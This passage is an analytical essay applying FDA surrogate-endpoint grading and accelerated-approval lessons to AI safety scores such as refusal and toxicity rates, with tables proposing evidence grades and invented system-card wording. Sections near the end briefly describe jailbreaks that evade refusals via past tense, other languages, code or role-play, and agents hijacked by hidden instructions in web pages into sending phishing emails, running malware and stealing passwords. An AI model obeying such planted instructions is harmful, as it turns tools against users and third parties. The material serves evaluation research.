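- A **reasonably likely** surrogate has a strong rationale, from its mechanism or from population studies, but too little clinical data to validate it.
- A **validated** surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit.

Even a validated surrogate is less desirable than a direct measure of the outcome. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA prefers, in its new draft guidance, trials that measure the clinical outcome whenever that is feasible.

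According to *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017), Germany's assessment agency considers a surrogate proven only if the entire 95% interval for the correlation is at or above its cutoff of 0.85, and disproven if the entire interval is at most 0.7. The kidney surrogate passes at the trial level because its interval starts at about 0.91. The result from the eight invented releases would count as unclear.

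### Selling a drug while the trial runs

Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, lets a company sell a drug that improves a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit, while a trial tests whether patients do benefit. The drug must treat a serious disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, according to FDA and NIH's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). Some of the first AIDS drugs reached patients because they raised CD4 counts. Those drugs improved survival, but raising CD4 counts in a different way did not stop mothers from infecting their babies.

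Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* examined what happened to drugs after accelerated approval. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covered cancer drugs, and AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) gives the results. A 2025 study covered other products, including vaccines, and AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports its findings.

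| | Cancer drugs, approved 2013–2017 | Other products, approved 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 46 | 50 |
| Later received regular approval | 29 (63%) | 19 (38%) |
| Left the market | 10 (22%) | 3 (6%) |
| Still under accelerated approval | 7 (15%) | 28 (56%) |

Regular approval did not always mean that a trial had confirmed a benefit. Only 20 of the 46 cancer drugs (43%) showed a clinical benefit in their confirmatory trials, so at least nine gained regular approval without showing one. Among the other products, 10 of the 19 regular approvals relied on surrogates again, and 7 of the 19 used the same measure as the original approval.

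Seven of the cancer drugs had unfinished trials, and only about half of the rest had a confirmed benefit. Drugs without a confirmed benefit may still work, since a larger or longer trial could find an effect. The FDA had judged the drugs' surrogates good enough to act on, but no regulator has done the same for a refusal rate.

Delays were another weakness of the program. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that some companies had not enrolled any patients in the confirming trial more than a year after approval. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval. Companies must also report their progress about every 180 days, according to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, and the FDA can use a fast procedure to withdraw a drug if its maker neglects the trial.

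### What an AI version would need

An AI developer could use a similar arrangement for a new safeguard if it met five conditions:

1. It names a serious harm and explains why the safeguard should reduce it more than existing ones do.
2. It has checked the score against human labels and against live behavior.
3. A randomized rollout that measures the harm itself is under way on the day of release.
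4. It publishes progress reports and a date for the result.
5. It can quickly return to the old safeguard, and an outside body can require it to do so.

The third condition is harder to meet for AI than for drugs because new models are released so often. For the products other than cancer drugs, companies planned to submit their confirming trials a median of 4.6 years after approval, and few models stay in use that long. An AI trial would therefore have to test a kind of safeguard that the developer keeps using across several models, such as a filter for self-harm conversations.

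The fifth condition rules out models with downloadable weights. A developer can stop offering such a model but can't recall copies already downloaded, so the developer would need the confirming evidence before release.

A company also has little reason to finish a trial that might embarrass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes how Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, dealt with this problem. After the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on a disputed surrogate, Medicare agreed to pay for that class of drugs only for patients in approved studies. A government or large company that buys AI services could similarly require the developer to measure harm as a condition of the contract.

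### Grades for refusal and toxicity scores

The table applies the FDA's classes to the evidence on three harms and adds a class, "unsuitable", for a score that misses the main path to the harm. The grades are judgments, and someone who gave more weight to mechanism might raise one or two.

| Harm | Refusal score | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | **Candidate.** A bad reply could contribute to an injury, but a refusal could also leave a person in crisis without help. | **Unsuitable.** A gentle, polite reply can encourage suicide. |
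| Hate | **Candidate.** Refusals could hinder someone who wants thousands of abusive messages, but most people can write an insult themselves. | **Candidate.** Abusive text can hurt readers, but Germany's law may have reduced violence by making attacks harder to organize. |
| Criminal misuse | **Candidate.** Refusals cost attackers time, but many can switch to another model, and no trial has measured the effect on crime. | **Unsuitable.** A scam email is usually courteous. |

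None of these scores is validated, because nobody has estimated a trial-level association for any of them. They also fall short of "reasonably likely", because each mechanism has an obvious competing effect, such as displacement or over-refusal, and no study shows which is larger.

The toxicity score comes closest to being a valid surrogate for one narrow harm, a chatbot insulting its own users. The text itself does the damage, and being able to find insults elsewhere doesn't protect the user from the chatbot's. If people checked the labels on real conversations and a survey showed that users felt less hurt, "reasonably likely" would be a fair grade.

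The severity of a harm is a reason to use a safeguard even when the evidence for it is weak, but it does not make the evidence stronger. Refusals of requests about biological weapons therefore shouldn't get a higher evidence grade just because one successful attack could kill so many people.

### What a system card may state

RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Accelerated Approval Labeling Guidance* reports that the label of a drug with accelerated approval must briefly describe any uncertainty about the expected benefit. FDA's *Project Confirm* gives the standard text, which names the surrogate and warns that "continued approval for this indication may be contingent upon verification". A system card could include a similar disclosure, with different wording for each grade.

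| Grade | Acceptable wording (invented examples) | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | "The classifier rated 12 of 1,000 replies as toxic." | Any mention of the harm as a reason for the test |
| Candidate | "The model declined 450 of 500 requests for malware. We don't know whether this reduces hacking." | "The model is safer against hackers." |
| Reasonably likely | "We expect this filter to reduce injuries. A randomized rollout is testing this, and we will publish the result by June." | "The filter reduces injuries." |
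| Validated | "In 30 randomized comparisons of similar filters, gains of this size predicted 5% to 25% fewer injuries." | The same claim about a new kind of safeguard |

The first half of the candidate wording, about the test itself, also needs support. Kaur proposes a "claims ladder" that gives the number of independent prompts a developer must test without a failure before making each stronger claim. The figures compare a given failure rate with a rate half as high.

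| What a test with no failures supports | 1 failure in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds in favor of the lower rate double | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with the higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds in favor of the lower rate rise tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds in favor of the lower rate rise a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

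A test of any size also supports an upper limit on the failure rate for similar prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to support the tenfold claim at a failure rate of 1 in 100, but at 1 in 1,000 they support only the upper limit.

How strong a claim the developer needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur's rule is that the odds must shift by a factor of at least

L × O,

where L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe release is 100 times as costly and the odds are even, the developer needs the hundredfold claim. Even that claim covers only requests like those in the test.

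### A checklist for the rest of the card

For medical trials that rely on a surrogate, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) adds nine items to the standard checklist for trial plans. The items draw on a survey of 195 people, including researchers, regulators and patients. The second column shows what a system card might report for a new filter against hacking requests.

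| What the checklist requires | A system card's answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| The surrogate and the target outcome | The refusal rate stands in for money lost to break-ins |
| The reason for using a surrogate | Companies often discover break-ins months later |
| Other surrogates considered | The rate of useful attack code in live traffic, which was too rare to measure |
| Evidence that the surrogate is valid, in general and in this setting | None for either |
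| Whether the sample size reflects the smallest gain that predicts a benefit | No, because nobody knows that threshold |
| Plans to confirm the effect on the target outcome | A comparison of customers with and without the filter |
| Whether the study can detect harms of the intervention | Only partly, since it includes few requests from defenders |
| Whether and how participants will learn that the study uses a surrogate | A notice before they join |
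| Access to the data | Outside researchers can request counts for each group |

The "none" in the fourth row is the most useful answer for a reader, and the checklist explicitly calls for researchers to report a lack of evidence. Manyara's team found no published plan in which researchers told participants that the trial relied on a surrogate, so they adapted one as an example.

AI companies often omit even basic counts from their safety results. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of trials.

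### Testing the wording on real claims

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US models.

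The announcement makes three claims, each broader than the last. The narrowest is that DeepSeek's models are "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks" than US models. This claim is acceptable for the models tested because judge errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap, although the announcement does not give the number of requests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the model weights itself, so the result does not describe DeepSeek's own app or any filters it has.

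A broader claim is that these shortcomings "may pose a risk" to app developers, consumers and national security. With the word "may", the claim does not go beyond what a candidate surrogate can support, but it would be more useful with a specific harm for each group.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the broadest claim, saying the report shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation can't support that claim because it covered only one foreign company and did not measure harm to anyone.

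The ratio of 94% to 8% may not match the ratio of harm. In the same evaluation, the best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, so each failure by the US model could do more damage. A claim that fits the evidence would be: "With a common jailbreak, this DeepSeek model responded to 94% of malicious requests and US models to 8%. We have not measured the effect on crime."

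The figures also go out of date quickly. The jailbreak results from 2025 do not apply to DeepSeek V4, a newer model that CAISI tested in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports how capable that model was.

OpenAI's refusal figures for Astra and Sol are also acceptable as test results, but a headline calling Astra five times safer against hackers would need level 1 evidence.

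### When a validation lapses

If researchers eventually validated one of these scores, the result would hold only while the conditions of their studies lasted. Four kinds of change could invalidate it.

Developers train models toward safety scores, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In detoxification experiments by Welbl and colleagues, for example, most of the high scores that remained after the strongest interventions were false alarms, so further training against that classifier would mostly have removed harmless text.

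Refusal training can have a similar result. Kaur cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play. Some models that do very well on familiar attacks do much worse on new ones, which suggests that training tied their refusals to the wording of a request rather than its danger.

Goodhart's law can apply even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. If half the variation in scores is random error, the winner's true lead over the average version will, on average, be only half its measured lead. Retesting the winner on new prompts corrects this only if the error came from the choice of prompts, because an error that the judge makes every time will remain. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some prompts secret so that developers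 can't train on them.

**The safeguard is of a new kind.** A link between safety scores and real-world harm that researchers established for refusal training may not hold for safe completions, just as evidence on statins is a poor guide to fibrates.

A score that predicts injuries among adults may not predict them after a company opens its chatbot to teenagers. It may also become less predictive when attackers change their methods.

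A refusal score validated on chatbots would not cover attacks that hijack agents, which are models with tools. The score measures how a model responds to harmful requests from its user, but an agent can do damage even when the user's request is harmless, because someone else has hidden instructions in a web page or email that it reads. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

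The Federation of American Scientists wants the FDA to review its surrogates every year and drop those that fail. AI developers would need to review theirs more often, at least whenever one of these four changes occurs.

### Whether to act before validation

The main argument for acting early is that people come to harm while researchers wait. *Project Confirm* reports that accelerated approval made cancer drugs available a median of 3.1 years sooner. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 Medicare patients got early access to drugs for 90 uses and together gained about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months each.

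The same study also supports the other side. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients got a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% got one for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, and the estimate does not count side effects.

Kemp and Prasad argue that regulators should use a surrogate only after the trial of the real outcome has recruited all its patients. Their example is bevacizumab, which the FDA approved for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed the cancer's growth by 5.9 months. Later trials found that it did not lengthen or improve patients' lives and had substantial side effects, and the approval ended in 2011. They also doubt that surrogates save as much time as people think, because companies may use them to test drugs on patients with earlier-stage disease, where the market is larger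 but results take longer.

A good safety score can also falsely reassure people. A parent may let a child use a chatbot because of it, and a regulator may stop asking for better evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a bad measure can lead to needless restrictions on safe systems.

Developers have options besides waiting and releasing a safeguard to everyone. Suppose a chatbot's users suffer 500 serious injuries a month, and a new safeguard has a 60% chance of preventing 100 of them each month and a 40% chance of causing 50 more. The expected results over three years are as follows.

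| Decision | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|
| Never release the safeguard | 0 |
| Release it to everyone without a trial | 1,440 |
| Give it to a random half for six months, then keep or drop it | 1,920 |

The trial does best because it usually shows whether the safeguard works, and half of the users get the safeguard in the meantime. The figure assumes that the trial's result is always correct, which is nearly true with about 3,000 injuries to compare. Releasing to everyone at once is better only if the safeguard has more than about an 85% chance of working. A candidate surrogate can't justify that much confidence, given that only about half of the cancer drugs with finished trials had a confirmed benefit.

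Developers can't run a trial for harms as rare as a biological attack, so they have to decide based only on the mechanism by which a safeguard might reduce harm. A cheap safeguard with few side effects may be worth having even if it probably does little.

A good score on a candidate surrogate can be enough to justify adding a safeguard to an existing model, but not to justify releasing a more dangerous model, which is much riskier. If a filter added to an existing model turns out to be useless, the public is roughly where it started. But if the developer relied on that filter to release a model that can break into hardened systems, the public is worse off than if the developer had waited.
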